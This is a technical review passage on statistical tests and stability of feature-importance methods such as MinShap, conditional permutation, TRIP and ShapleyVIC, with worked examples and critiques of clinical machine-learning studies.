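*MinShap*, which replaces Shapley's average contribution with the smallest one, tests the conditional independence null.

Its example is a chain in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and $X_3$ affects the outcome, with independent noise of variance 1 at each step. For instance, a gene might affect an enzyme, which affects cholesterol, which affects the arteries. The table shows how much each feature reduces the squared error for each order in which the features are added.

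| Order | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add nothing. Their Shapley values are positive all the same, while the minimum is zero for both.

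#### The theorem and a missing condition

The theorem states that the minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others combined. It relies on null monotonicity, meaning that a feature that adds nothing to some subset also adds nothing to any larger one. *MinShap* derives this condition by assuming that the outcome does not influence any feature and that independence between variables never results from effects that cancel exactly.

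These assumptions are not enough to guarantee the theorem's conclusion. Creatinine adds nothing to the empty subset, because on its own it is unrelated to the outcome, but it adds a lot once albumin is known. Its minimum contribution is therefore zero, and MinShap would discard it even though it doubles the explained variance. The proof does not account for links that pass through an unmeasured cause, here kidney damage, which raises albumin and also determines the outcome. The conclusion holds if every common cause of the features and the outcome is itself among the features. Clinical datasets rarely meet that condition, because the disease process is usually unmeasured.

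#### Estimating the minimum

In practice, the analyst draws $K$ random orders of the features and trains a model at every step of each order. A feature is significant at the 0.05 level if its smallest improvement is more than about 2.45 standard errors above zero. A variant called Max-p converts the improvements to p-values and uses the largest.

With too few orders, a redundant feature can pass. In the worst case, its redundancy shows only when it comes after all the real predictors. With eight real predictors, a random order places it last one time in nine, so the chance that it never comes last is 15% with 16 orders and 0.3% with 50. But each extra order is another chance for noise to shrink a real predictor's improvement enough to make it fail. If a real predictor passed 90% of the time in each of 50 independent orders, it would pass all of them only 0.5% of the time. The actual loss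 is smaller because all the orders use the same patients, so their results aren't independent.

#### Results at different sample sizes

*MinShap* compares its method with two others that test conditional independence. LOCO (leave one covariate out) retrains the model without the feature and checks whether the error grows. GCM (the generalized covariance measure) predicts both the outcome and the feature from the remaining features and tests whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated.

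With 3000 records, 20 features and XGBoost, MinShap and Max-p were more accurate than LOCO and GCM in all four simulated designs and controlled the type I error rate. LOCO selected too many irrelevant features, and GCM missed real ones. MinShap's selections were also more stable. The average overlap between the features selected in two simulations, where 1 means identical sets, was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap, 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO and 0.51 to 0.84 for GCM. When LOCO was rerun on many half-samples, keeping only the features it selected at least 80% of the time, it did about as well as MinShap in three of the four designs but took much longer.

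In simulations with 100 to 3000 records, the ranking reversed at the small sizes, where LOCO and GCM balanced real and false findings better because MinShap missed many real predictors. *MinShap* therefore offers less strict versions, which need only some of the $K$ orders to show an improvement. These detected more in small samples, but the required number of orders was set to whichever value gave the best selection in the simulations, which an analyst with real patients cannot do.

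On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, MinShap with XGBoost selected body mass index and a blood-fat measure. GCM selected both of these plus blood pressure and sex, and its models had a lower squared prediction error (3228 against 3455, with standard errors of 130 and 113), so MinShap may well have missed real predictors.

### Shuffling a correlated feature

Many tests shuffle one feature's column in the test data and measure how much the model's error grows, a score called permutation importance. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, only about 0.2% of patients have values more than two standard deviations apart, but shuffling one of the columns raises this to about 16%. Shuffling can produce, for example, a very tall adult with the weight of a small child. The training data contain few or no such patients, so the model's predictions for them are close to arbitrary.

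Marginal SHAP creates the same kind of unrealistic patient, a problem that also affected the population confidence intervals. Shadow features leave the real columns intact, but they lose the correlation with real predictors through which a redundant feature can receive credit.

False positives follow even for a simple linear model. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023), work out what happens to a feature that has no effect of its own but correlates with ones that do. With two features, the permutation importance of the useless $X_2$ approaches

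$$2\,b_2\times\rho\times(1-b_1),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and 1 is the true coefficient of $X_1$. For the ridge regression above, $b_1$ is about 0.53 and $b_2$ about 0.25, so shuffling $X_2$ raises the squared error by about 0.18, from 1.09 to 1.28. More test patients only make this increase more significant. The increase is real for this model, which does use $X_2$, but it is a false positive for the conditional independence null.

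### Conditional permutation

Chamma and colleagues keep the part of a feature that the others can predict and shuffle the rest.

1. Train the model of the outcome on the training patients.
2. For the test patients, predict feature $j$ from the other features with a random forest.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the patients and add them back to the predictions. Each patient now has a new value of feature $j$ that fits the patient's other features.
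4. Measure how much the outcome model's error grows. Repeat the shuffle many times and average.
5. Divide the average by its estimated standard error and read the p-value from the normal distribution.

If the feature adds no information about the outcome once the others are known, replacing its value with another plausible one does not worsen the predictions on average. In the ridge example, the expected increase in error falls from 0.18 to zero.

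In simulations with 300 records and 100 features in ten correlated blocks, ordinary shuffling failed to control the type I error rate as the correlation rose to 0.8. Conditional shuffling kept the rate at the intended 5% and ranked the features equally well. When Chamma and colleagues then varied the sample size from 100 to 1000 records, with 50 features and a correlation of 0.8, only conditional shuffling controlled the error rate in all five types of simulated outcome.

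They also predicted personal characteristics of 8357 UK Biobank volunteers from brain scans and social variables. For age, conditional shuffling did not flag 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary shuffling flagged. Nobody knows which of the 16 are irrelevant, but the direction of the difference matches the simulations.

Their benchmark also included LOCO, which controlled its error rate with 1000 records but had low power. *MinShap*, by contrast, found that LOCO selected too many irrelevant features. LOCO's performance evidently depends on the implementation or the data, so MinShap's advantage over it may not hold in other settings.

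The conditional method depends on how well the forest in step 2 captures the dependence between features. If the forest in the ridge example captured only half of the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$, shuffling would still raise the squared error by about 0.07. Chamma and colleagues found that the p-values were well calibrated when they tuned the forest properly. The forest has very little data to learn from in a study with 30 test patients and 50 features.

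### TRIP, a check on shuffled data

Conditional methods take more computation, so Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test of whether ordinary shuffling is safe for random forests. They add a column of uniform random numbers before training, then shuffle each feature in turn and measure the average distance between each altered patient and the training patients in the same leaves. If shuffling a feature produces unrealistic patients, this distance is larger than after shuffling the random column. A permutation test on the paired distances gives the p-value.

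A small p-value here is a warning about the importance score, not evidence that the feature matters. In simulations with 500 records and eight features, two of them correlated, the p-values for the correlated pair were 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent feature was above 0.5. The test also flagged a pair of features that were the sine and cosine of the same angle, which a correlation table would have missed because their correlation is zero.

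Weak correlation is harder to detect. For a block of three features with a correlation of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7, but ordinary shuffling inflated the features' importance only slightly.

With 50 to 150 records, the test could no longer flag correlated features as the number of features rose from 10 to 250, because distances become similar in high dimensions. For a prostate-cancer dataset with 102 training patients, Foote and Krizanc first reduced 630 genes to seven combined components. Three components looked unreliable, but the evidence was weak because there were only 34 test patients. A large p-value in a study of that size does not show that shuffling was safe.

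### Near-duplicates that swap ranks

When two features are almost copies of each other, a model can rely on either one and predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives a general limit from this. It considers three properties of a feature ranking:

- **Faithful:** the ranking agrees with the importance scores of the model it describes.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
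- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

Suppose the model from one training run gives feature A a higher score than feature B, and the model from another run gives the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say A. A stable ranking then puts A first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

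The proof almost restates its premise, and it holds for any two features whose order changes between runs, correlated or not. How much it matters depends on how often the order changes, which *The Attribution Impossibility* measures on a breast-cancer dataset of 569 patients, using 50 XGBoost models trained from different seeds. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and they swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. With neural networks, they swapped in 40%. Correlation alone was not enough to cause frequent swaps. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and they swapped in only 2% of comparisons.

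Conditional SHAP gives near-copies closer scores but does not stabilize their order. If the model uses only $X_1$ and the correlation is 0.98, the marginal scores are 0.80 and 0, while the conditional scores are 0.42 and 0.39. A model that used only $X_2$ would reverse them. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that conditional SHAP leaves the order unstable for any two features with equal effects and symmetric roles. Its simulations on this point are less useful because they used a mode of the SHAP package that does not compute conditional SHAP, and because two of its tables report different swap rates, 48% and 0%, for the same correlation of 0.9 and difference in effects of 0.2.

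The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP scores of many models and to accept ties. For the perimeter and area pair, the swap rate was 45% with single models, 30% with averages of 25 models and zero with averages of 50. There were only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 was the same, and the zero is probably automatic.

### Testing groups of features

Near-copies are a problem for conditional tests too, because each feature in the pair adds almost nothing once the other is known. Both can then be non-significant even if the quantity they measure is a strong predictor. Chamma and colleagues point out that this follows from the definition of conditional importance and suggest testing groups of variables, such as the genes in a pathway or the measurements from one brain region.

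Testing correlated features jointly can greatly increase power. Suppose there are 100 patients, $X_1$ has a true coefficient of 0.3, and $X_2$ is a near-copy of $X_1$ with a correlation of 0.98 and no effect of its own. An ordinary test of $X_1$ in a model that includes both features has about 9% power. A joint test of the null hypothesis that both coefficients are zero has about 76% power. If $X_2$ were left out of the model, the test of $X_1$ would have 85% power.

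Correlated features can also be tested as a group with conditional permutation. The analyst predicts each feature in the group from the features outside it, then shuffles the prediction errors among patients, giving each patient the full set of errors from one other patient. This keeps the grouped features correlated with one another. The null hypothesis becomes that the group adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known.

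To score a group of features with SHAP, the analyst adds the features' signed SHAP values for each patient, then averages the absolute values of these sums across patients. Adding the features' individual mean absolute SHAP values instead can overstate the group's importance, as the two examples at the start of this section show.

| Pair | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ | Sum of the two scores | Group score |
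|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copy, conditional SHAP | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Albumin and creatinine, marginal SHAP | 1.13 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 0.80 |

A group of useless features still gets a non-zero score, so the group score needs a null distribution just as a single score does.

The analyst has to choose the groups without looking at the outcome, using either biology or the correlations among the features. *The Attribution Impossibility* groups features with correlations above 0.5 and recommends reporting each group's total importance and noting that the order of features within a group is unstable. Grouping also reduces the number of tests. With 40 proteins in eight groups, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00625 instead of 0.00125.

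A significant result for a group of correlated features does not identify which feature is responsible. This may not matter for prediction, where a clinic can choose the cheaper or more reliable measurement. A claim about mechanism does require knowing which feature is responsible, and that evidence has to come from patients whose two measurements differ. If the measurements have a correlation of 0.98, only about 1% of patients have values more than half a standard deviation apart, or about one patient in a study of 100.

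## Whether attributions repeat when the data, the sample size or the model changes

Features that nearly duplicate one measurement often swap ranks, as in the breast-cancer models of *The Attribution Impossibility*, but other features can swap too. In several studies, researchers measured how often ranks change when the data or the model changes.

### New training sets from the same data

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, ran the largest of these studies. They used 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, ranging from 71 records with 4088 genetic features to more than 50,000 blog posts. They split each dataset at random 100 times, trained on 70% of the records each time, and ranked the features with about 20 methods, including SHAP applied to ridge regression, random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. They varied only the split for these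 models, and added random noise to the data only to test clustering and dimension reduction.

They compared the top ten features of two runs by average overlap. If $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ features in the two runs,

$$\text{AO}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10}\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}.$$

A score of 1 means the lists are identical. Swapping the first and second features lowers the score to 0.90, while replacing only the tenth lowers it to 0.99.

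Many scores were far below that. On a DNA dataset, permutation importance for a random forest scored over 0.9 and every other method scored below 0.3. Logistic ridge regression scored 0.81 on one high-dimensional dataset and 0.22 on another. Shapley values and the neural-network methods were the least stable on average, and random forests, with either their built-in or permutation importance, were the most stable.

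The poor result for SHAP may have causes other than the Shapley formula. In the classification tasks, the neural networks were trained for only two passes through the data. Gan and colleagues also describe summing or averaging each feature's SHAP values over the records, without mentioning absolute values. If they kept the signs, positive and negative values would cancel, and the ranking could be mostly noise.

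Scores from different datasets are also hard to compare because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of features. Two random rankings of $p$ features have an expected overlap of $5.5/p$, which is 0.42 for the wine dataset with 13 features and almost zero for a dataset with 13,000 genes. The typical score of about 0.9 on the wine data is therefore less impressive than the 0.81 above on the gene data.

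Any two of the training sets share about 70% of their records, so the scores overstate how well a ranking would repeat in new patients, as they do with repeated cross-validation.

### Accuracy and stability

Gan and colleagues found little evidence that more accurate models give more repeatable explanations. Liu and Udell had already studied how accuracy affects the quality of an interpretation in their paper *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*. Gan and colleagues first checked whether the more accurate methods were more stable within each dataset. After a Bonferroni correction, they found a link in only two of the 13 classification datasets and two of the 13 regression datasets. In one of those four, the link came from neural networks that were both inaccurate and unstable. They then checked whether each method was more stable on the datasets it predicted better, and found no significant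 link for any method.

This is good evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee a stable ranking, but weaker evidence that accuracy and stability are unrelated. With 13 datasets and 13 methods, even a correlation of 0.5 would give a Bonferroni-adjusted p-value of 1, and several methods did have positive slopes.

Accuracy also depends on things that have little to do with stability, such as how much of the outcome the features can explain. On the wine data, the models were only moderately accurate but most rankings were stable. In the running example, halving the study from 100 to 50 patients lowers $R^2$ on new patients only slightly, from about 0.485 to 0.47. But the standard error of $b_2$ rises from 0.10 to 0.14, so the useless feature's score is 40% larger on average.

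### The same data with another seed or another model

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across all 190 pairs of 20 training seeds, using two measures that led to opposite conclusions. Spearman's correlation compares the full rankings. The Jaccard index compares the top-five lists by dividing the number of features that appear in both by the number that appear in either.

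| Model | Spearman correlation, all 47 features | Jaccard index, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.92 | Below the tree models |
| Tree ensembles | 0.76–0.79 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Neural network | Not the highest | 0.38 |

The tree ensembles had many features with scores near zero, and the order of these features changed from seed to seed. The top features were much more stable. A Jaccard index of 0.80 corresponds to about 4.4 shared features out of five, and 0.38 to about 2.7.

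The two measures also gave different results when the study compared different types of model. Full rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 because all the models gave most features little importance. But the most important features differed substantially between models whose accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. Matijevic and Yau report SHAP correlations of 0.894 and 0.965 between differently trained models on two heart-disease datasets, but these correlations don't show whether the top few features kept the same ranks.

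Gan and colleagues also found that support vector machines and logistic ridge regression made the same prediction for about 92% of test records, but the average overlap of their top-ten feature lists was only 0.34.

Changing only the number of explained records has much less effect. In *$\phi$-Table*, SHAP rankings computed from 50 to 300 records agreed closely with those computed from up to 600. The model stayed fixed, so this shows how many records an analyst needs to explain but not how many are needed to train the model.

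### Removing patients or removing features

Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* that whether to trust the feature ranking of a model that predicts poorly depends on why it predicts poorly. Medical researchers often distrust such rankings. Lee and colleagues degraded models in two ways and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full dataset.

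1. Train random forests on 100 bootstrap samples of the full data, then average the AUC and the feature ranks.
2. For data cutting, halve the number of records and repeat. For feature cutting, halve the number of features instead, removing the most important ones first.
3. If the AUC changes by more than 0.05 in one step, add an intermediate step.
4. Stop when the AUC falls below 0.55 or the data run out.

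The importance score was the forest's built-in Gini importance, not SHAP. They measured agreement with the original ranks in four ways, including Spearman's correlation.

In three simulated datasets, each with 10,000 records and 20 independent features, removing records changed the feature ranking slowly while the AUC stayed above about 0.8, and quickly once it fell below that. Removing features hardly changed the order of the remaining ones, even at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7. With only 10 records, the AUC was 0.68 and the scores of neighboring features overlapped heavily. With all the records and only 10 features, the AUC was lower, at 0.62, but the scores were still distinct.

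Lee and colleagues compared removing features with removing patients on six real medical datasets of 198 to 1569 patients. Removing features preserved the ranking better in three datasets, and removing patients did so in the other three. Only two of the differences were significant, one favoring each method. When they first deleted strongly correlated features, the results shifted in favor of removing features in 16 of 20 analyses.

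The running example suggests why the real data were less clear. Leaving out $X_1$ raises the standard error of $b_2$ to 0.14, the same increase as from shuffling the outcome or losing half the patients. With 10,000 records, the standard error rises only from 0.010 to 0.014, which hardly matters. Correlation between the features is another problem. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, deleting $X_1$ gives the useless $X_2$ a true coefficient of 0.8, because $X_2$ now stands in for $X_1$. The rank of $X_2$ then changes for a good reason, but the comparison counts the change as instability.

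Lee and colleagues also give a probability argument. Suppose all features are yes/no and a patient has the disease when a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. To learn that feature $j$ matters more than feature $i$, the training data must include patients near the threshold who have one feature but not the other, in both combinations. If $d$ patients are close enough to the threshold, the chance of seeing both combinations is

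$$g_d=1-2\left(\tfrac34\right)^d+\left(\tfrac12\right)^d .$$

The chance of seeing both combinations is 13% with two such patients, 56% with five and 89% with ten. With 20 features whose weights rise in equal steps, the paper's approximation implies that a sample of 100 patients has only about a 1% chance of containing both combinations for two neighboring features. The approximation assumes that the sums are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they cluster around the middle, which raises the chance to about 10% if the threshold is also in the middle. A study of this size therefore cannot reliably rank neighboring features, although it can often separate the strongest from the weakest.

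They advise removing some of the patients and checking whether the AUC falls. If it doesn't, they suggest that the model lacks predictors rather than patients, and that its ranking may still be valid. This check is useful for a badly undersized study, but the halved study above would pass it despite having a much noisier $b_2$. They also recommend testing whether neighboring features have significantly different scores across the bootstrap runs. As with extra rounds of BorutaShap, enough runs would make any difference significant without adding patients.

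### Many models that predict almost equally well

Many models usually fit a dataset with nearly the same error, and they can rely on different features. The Rashomon set is all the models within a chosen tolerance of the best one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the near-optimal trees. Kendall's tau between the ranking from the single best tree and the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.69 on a breast dataset and −0.22 on a bank dataset. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised tau to 0.89, 0.91 and 0.64.

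The Shapley variable importance cloud (ShapleyVIC) turns this idea into a test. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for regression models, and *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models* (Ning, Liu and Liu, 2022) extended it to other kinds of model. The regression version works as follows.

1. Fit a regression to the training patients.
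2. Draw new sets of coefficients at random around the fitted ones. The draws follow the coefficients' estimated covariance matrix, multiplied by a random factor.
3. Keep a model if its loss (average prediction error) is at most 5% above the minimum. Continue until there are about 350 models.
4. Compute each feature's SAGE value in every model. SAGE divides the reduction in loss, so it can be negative.
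5. Pool the values with a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats each model as if it were a separate study.

If $\bar m$ is the pooled average over $M$ models and $\hat\tau^2$ is the estimated variance between models, the 95% prediction interval is

$$\bar m\pm t_{M-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\operatorname{var}(\bar m)} ,$$

where $t_{M-2}$ is about 1.97 for 350 models. The interval estimates where the feature's importance would fall in another near-optimal model. A feature is significant if the whole interval lies above zero. The null hypothesis therefore concerns the set of near-optimal regressions, not the population.

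In the first test, on 7214 criminal defendants, race had the second-highest mean absolute SHAP in the best model for predicting reoffending. Its ShapleyVIC value, pooled across 350 models, was slightly negative and not significant. Ning and colleagues conclude that its apparent importance was probably noise. However, ShapleyVIC also uses SAGE instead of SHAP, so pooling more models may not fully explain the difference.

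The second test used 20,000 intensive-care patients and 21 features. Creatinine ranked 13th on average but was among the top seven in 19 of the 350 models. A hospital could therefore choose a model that relies heavily on creatinine or one that doesn't, with little difference in accuracy.

Many of the intensive-care features were correlated, which can produce negative SAGE values. The method therefore takes the absolute SAGE value of any feature whose variance inflation factor exceeds 2, meaning that the other features explain more than half of its variance. Ning and colleagues call this a pragmatic solution, but it would count a correlated feature as important even if it consistently made predictions slightly worse.

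### A tolerance that ignores the sample size

The 5% tolerance stays the same whether a study has 100 patients or 10,000, although sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. In the running example, with squared error as the loss and the same patients used for every step, the minimum loss is about 1, so a near-optimal model can add at most 0.05. Moving the coefficient of $X_2$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta^2$ to the loss, so the coefficient can move up to 0.22 in either direction, regardless of the study's size.

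The SAGE value of $X_2$ in such a model is $b_2^2-\delta^2$. Averaging over near-optimal models and forming the interval makes $X_2$ significant when $|b_2|$ exceeds roughly 0.17, so the test behaves like a fixed cut-off.

| Patients | Type I error rate | Power for a coefficient of 0.15 | Power of the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 22% | about 45% | 18% |
| 100 | about 9% | about 42% | 32% |
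| 400 | under 0.1% | about 34% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0% | under 5% | 100% |

With more features, the 5% is spread over more coefficients, so each coefficient varies less and the cut-off falls. With 20 independent features, the cut-off is below 0.1, and a useless feature would pass in under a tenth of studies with 500 patients but in about a third of those with 150. These figures are for linear regression, so they are only a guide to the logistic models that ShapleyVIC normally uses.

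In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) show how much the set of near-optimal models can vary when a small dataset is resampled. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from 124 simulated records and found all the near-optimal decision trees for each. The number of trees per sample ranged from ten to over ten thousand. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the trees in one sample, so some good models did not rely on it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where every good model relied on it.

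Their remedy is to find the set of near-optimal models for each bootstrap sample, record how a feature's importance is distributed across that set, and average these distributions over the samples. The result reflects both the choice of patients and the choice of model. The method accepts any bounded importance score, including SHAP, but with mean absolute SHAP its intervals would still exclude zero for most useless features, for the same reason that ordinary bootstrap intervals do.

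### Cutting a clinical cohort to 2500 and 500 patients

*Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how ShapleyVIC performs with fewer patients. The cohort was 7490 people in Singapore whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and restarted after resuscitation, of whom 1154 (15.4%) survived to discharge or for 30 days. The main analysis used 20 features, 4494 training patients and 250 near-optimal logistic regressions. The team repeated this analysis on random samples of 2500 and 500 patients and compared it with an ordinary logistic regression.

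| Training patients | ShapleyVIC | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 4494 | 13 of 20 features significant | 10 of 20 significant, 8 of them shared with ShapleyVIC |
| 2500 | Same top ten features, some changes of significance among the other ten | 7th and 9th features no longer significant |
| 500 | Mostly the same features, plus gender and bystander use of a defibrillator | 4 of 20 significant |

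In three more samples of 500 patients, logistic regression consistently found only two features, the initial heart rhythm and the use of an advanced airway. ShapleyVIC generally recovered the important features from the main analysis. In further simulations it performed reasonably well with 250 patients, but its findings were unstable with 150. At the cohort's survival rate, 150 patients would include only about 23 survivors.

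A valid test has to detect fewer effects when the sample shrinks to a ninth of its size, unless the effects are very strong. ShapleyVIC detected about as many, as we would expect from a test with a fixed tolerance. Ning and colleagues present this stability as an advantage over logistic regression, but they also report that false positives became more likely in smaller samples, and they suggest bootstrapping to check the results.

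The comparison still helps a researcher with 500 similar patients judge which ShapleyVIC findings would probably match those from a few thousand, and it shows that the order of the leading features may change. Such comparisons can also reveal a minimum sample size, as here, where the results broke down between 250 and 150 patients. That minimum depends on the number of features and how strongly they predict the outcome.

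### When the reference is also an estimate

The full cohort cannot show which findings are true, because its results are estimates too. Gender, for example, was not significant with 4494 patients but was significant with 500. This is a false positive when measured against the full cohort, but the fixed tolerance can hide a real, modest effect in a large sample, so the full-cohort result could be wrong. Studies of cardiac arrest disagree about whether gender matters, and the subsamples cannot resolve this disagreement.

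The comparison also cannot reveal an error that affects the full cohort and its subsamples alike. For example, the study used random forest and XGBoost only on the full training set, where the forest ranked all six continuous features above every categorical one, including heart rhythm. Tree-based scores are known for this bias, which could well appear in every subsample too and make the ranking look stable. Gan and colleagues saw an extreme case in clustering. One algorithm sorted bees into almost identical groups every time (0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but the groups matched the real species poorly (0.472).

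The true feature ranking is known only in simulated data, such as the 20-feature datasets of Lee and colleagues. Their ranking was simple, however, because the features were independent and their effects were additive.

Some clinical papers compare different importance scores instead of comparing one score across samples. *Externally validated explainable machine learning for postoperative recurrence prediction in early-stage NSCLC*, a lung-cancer study, ranked a measure of lung function second by SHAP, but the measure's permutation importance averaged −0.001 across five cross-validation folds, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The paper describes the measure's importance as unstable across resampling. However, a useless feature that the model relies on would also have a high SHAP rank and a permutation importance near zero, even if both scores were stable.

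*Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* reports a very stable SHAP feature ranking from a small cohort. Across 100 bootstrap samples of 165 children, each of the five leading features stayed in the top five in 98 to 100 samples. The standard deviation of each feature's mean absolute SHAP value was 12–18% of its average. The paper concludes that the ranking is not an artifact of sampling.

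The strength of this evidence depends on whether the team refitted the model for each sample, and the team describes only computing SHAP values. If the model was refitted and behaved like a linear regression, a spread of 12–18% would put each coefficient about six to eight standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that the coefficients are not zero. If the model stayed fixed, the spread comes only from differences in which children were sampled. For a normally distributed feature, 165 children would give a spread of about 6% even if the feature were useless, and skewed laboratory values would give more.

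## Evidence from small clinical datasets

Mutations in a tumor change some of its protein fragments, or peptides, and a personalized cancer vaccine works only if its designers pick peptides that provoke an immune response. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (November 2026), Ramón González reported how well 12 kinds of model predict which peptides do so. The dataset had 199 peptides, 129 of which had provoked a response in the laboratory. The models used seven features, including the gene each peptide came from and its HLA allele, the version of the molecule that displays the peptide on the cell surface.

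### A column of gene names with most of the credit

The most important feature differed between models. Three linear models, a neural network and a support vector machine each fit a separate weight for each gene. In these five, the gene received 68.7% to 81.7% of the total mean absolute SHAP and the HLA allele 8.4% to 14.3%. In the six tree-based models, the allele received 36.9% to 59.7% and the gene at most 3.7%.

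González then removed features and repeated the whole cross-validation (ablation). He measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the proportions correct in the two outcome groups, where guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over the 12 models, balanced accuracy was 0.719 with all features, 0.714 without the gene, and 0.629 without the gene and the allele. Removing the allele made all 12 models worse. The 12 results are not independent because they come from the same 199 peptides, but the models clearly performed almost as well without the gene.

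The gene feature's high SHAP share comes from how these models represent categories. Each gene becomes its own yes/no column, and the dataset has 173 genes for 199 peptides. Only three genes appear more than twice, and 153 peptides are the only ones from their gene. When a gene has only one peptide, the weight of its column depends on that peptide's outcome.

Suppose the other features predict a 0.65 chance of a response, and the model minimizes the squared error plus a penalty equal to the squared weight. If the peptide provoked a response, the remaining error is 0.35 and the gene's weight is half of that, 0.175. If it did not, the error is −0.65 and the weight is −0.325. The weights average about zero over the dataset, but their average absolute value is about 0.23, which is a large SHAP score for a column that has only memorized outcomes. In one of the linear models, the gene's SHAP values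 did fall into two separate clusters.

A new peptide usually comes from a gene with no weight in the model, so the memorized weights cannot help predict it. González computed SHAP on the same 199 peptides used to train the models. The gene's score would probably have been much smaller on held-out peptides.

The tree models' low gene shares may be due more to their settings than to the use of trees. Four of the six models had a minimum leaf size of three to ten peptides, so they could not split off a gene that appeared only once or twice.

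### What the shuffled columns can show

González also shuffled the gene, allele and tumor-type columns among the peptides, refitted each model and recomputed SHAP, five times per model. In four of the five models with a weight per gene, the real gene column's SHAP share was 0.98 to 1.04 times that of the shuffled column. The ratio was 1.45 for the support vector machine, but González drew no conclusion from it because the shuffled runs varied so little. In the tree models, the real allele column's share was 2.3 to 4.3 times that of the shuffled column.

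This shows that a gene share of 70% or 80% is not evidence that the gene matters, but it doesn't show that the gene is irrelevant. If every peptide came from a different gene, shuffling the gene column would only rename the genes, and the ratio would be 1 regardless of the biology. This is nearly the case for the 199 peptides.

The control also missed a useful feature. In linear discriminant analysis, the most accurate model, the real allele column did no better than the shuffled one. Yet removing the allele after the gene had already been removed lowered this model's balanced accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that noise in the weights has hidden a real effect.

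González shuffled all three columns together, so the null hypothesis is that gene, allele and tumor type are all unrelated to the outcome. The shares must add up to 100%, so when one column loses its signal, the others' shares change too. A stricter test would shuffle one column at a time, compare scores rather than shares, and use a few hundred shuffles instead of five. This would be easy to run because linear models train quickly on 199 records.

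### Could a useless feature pass a stability check?

Most clinical teams that check their SHAP results look for stability instead of comparing them with noise. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* calls a predictor stable if it meets three conditions over 100 bootstrap samples of 165 children. The previous section left open whether the model was refitted for each sample. The table uses a linear model to show how much refitting matters for a useless feature.

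| Condition | Reported for the top five | Useless feature, model fixed | Useless feature, model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top ten in at least 90% of samples | In the top five in 98–100% | Passes if it ranks clearly within the top ten | Depends on the strength of the other features |
| Standard deviation of the score below 30% of its average | 12–18% | Passes, at about 6% | Passes in about 0.1% of studies |
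| Same direction of effect in at least 85% of samples | 94–99% | Always passes | Passes in about 30% of studies |

If the team refitted the model, the second condition is a strict test, because it requires the coefficient to be more than about 3.4 standard errors from zero. Otherwise, none of the conditions tests a hypothesis about the disease. It is unclear from the reported figures whether the team refitted the model. The sign would almost never change for a coefficient six standard errors from zero or for the coefficient of a fixed linear model, yet the direction changed in up to 6% of samples, possibly because the support vector machine is not linear.

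Even with refitting, a useless feature can pass if the model gives it some of the credit for a correlated useful feature. In the earlier ridge example, the useless $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$ and would meet the second and third conditions in about nine of ten studies with 165 patients. The pneumonia model could have this problem because its top features included both the percentage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes.

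Respiratory distress, another of the top five predictors, is almost part of the outcome, because doctors gave oxygen for low blood oxygen or marked respiratory distress. It would pass a significance test but give doctors no new information.

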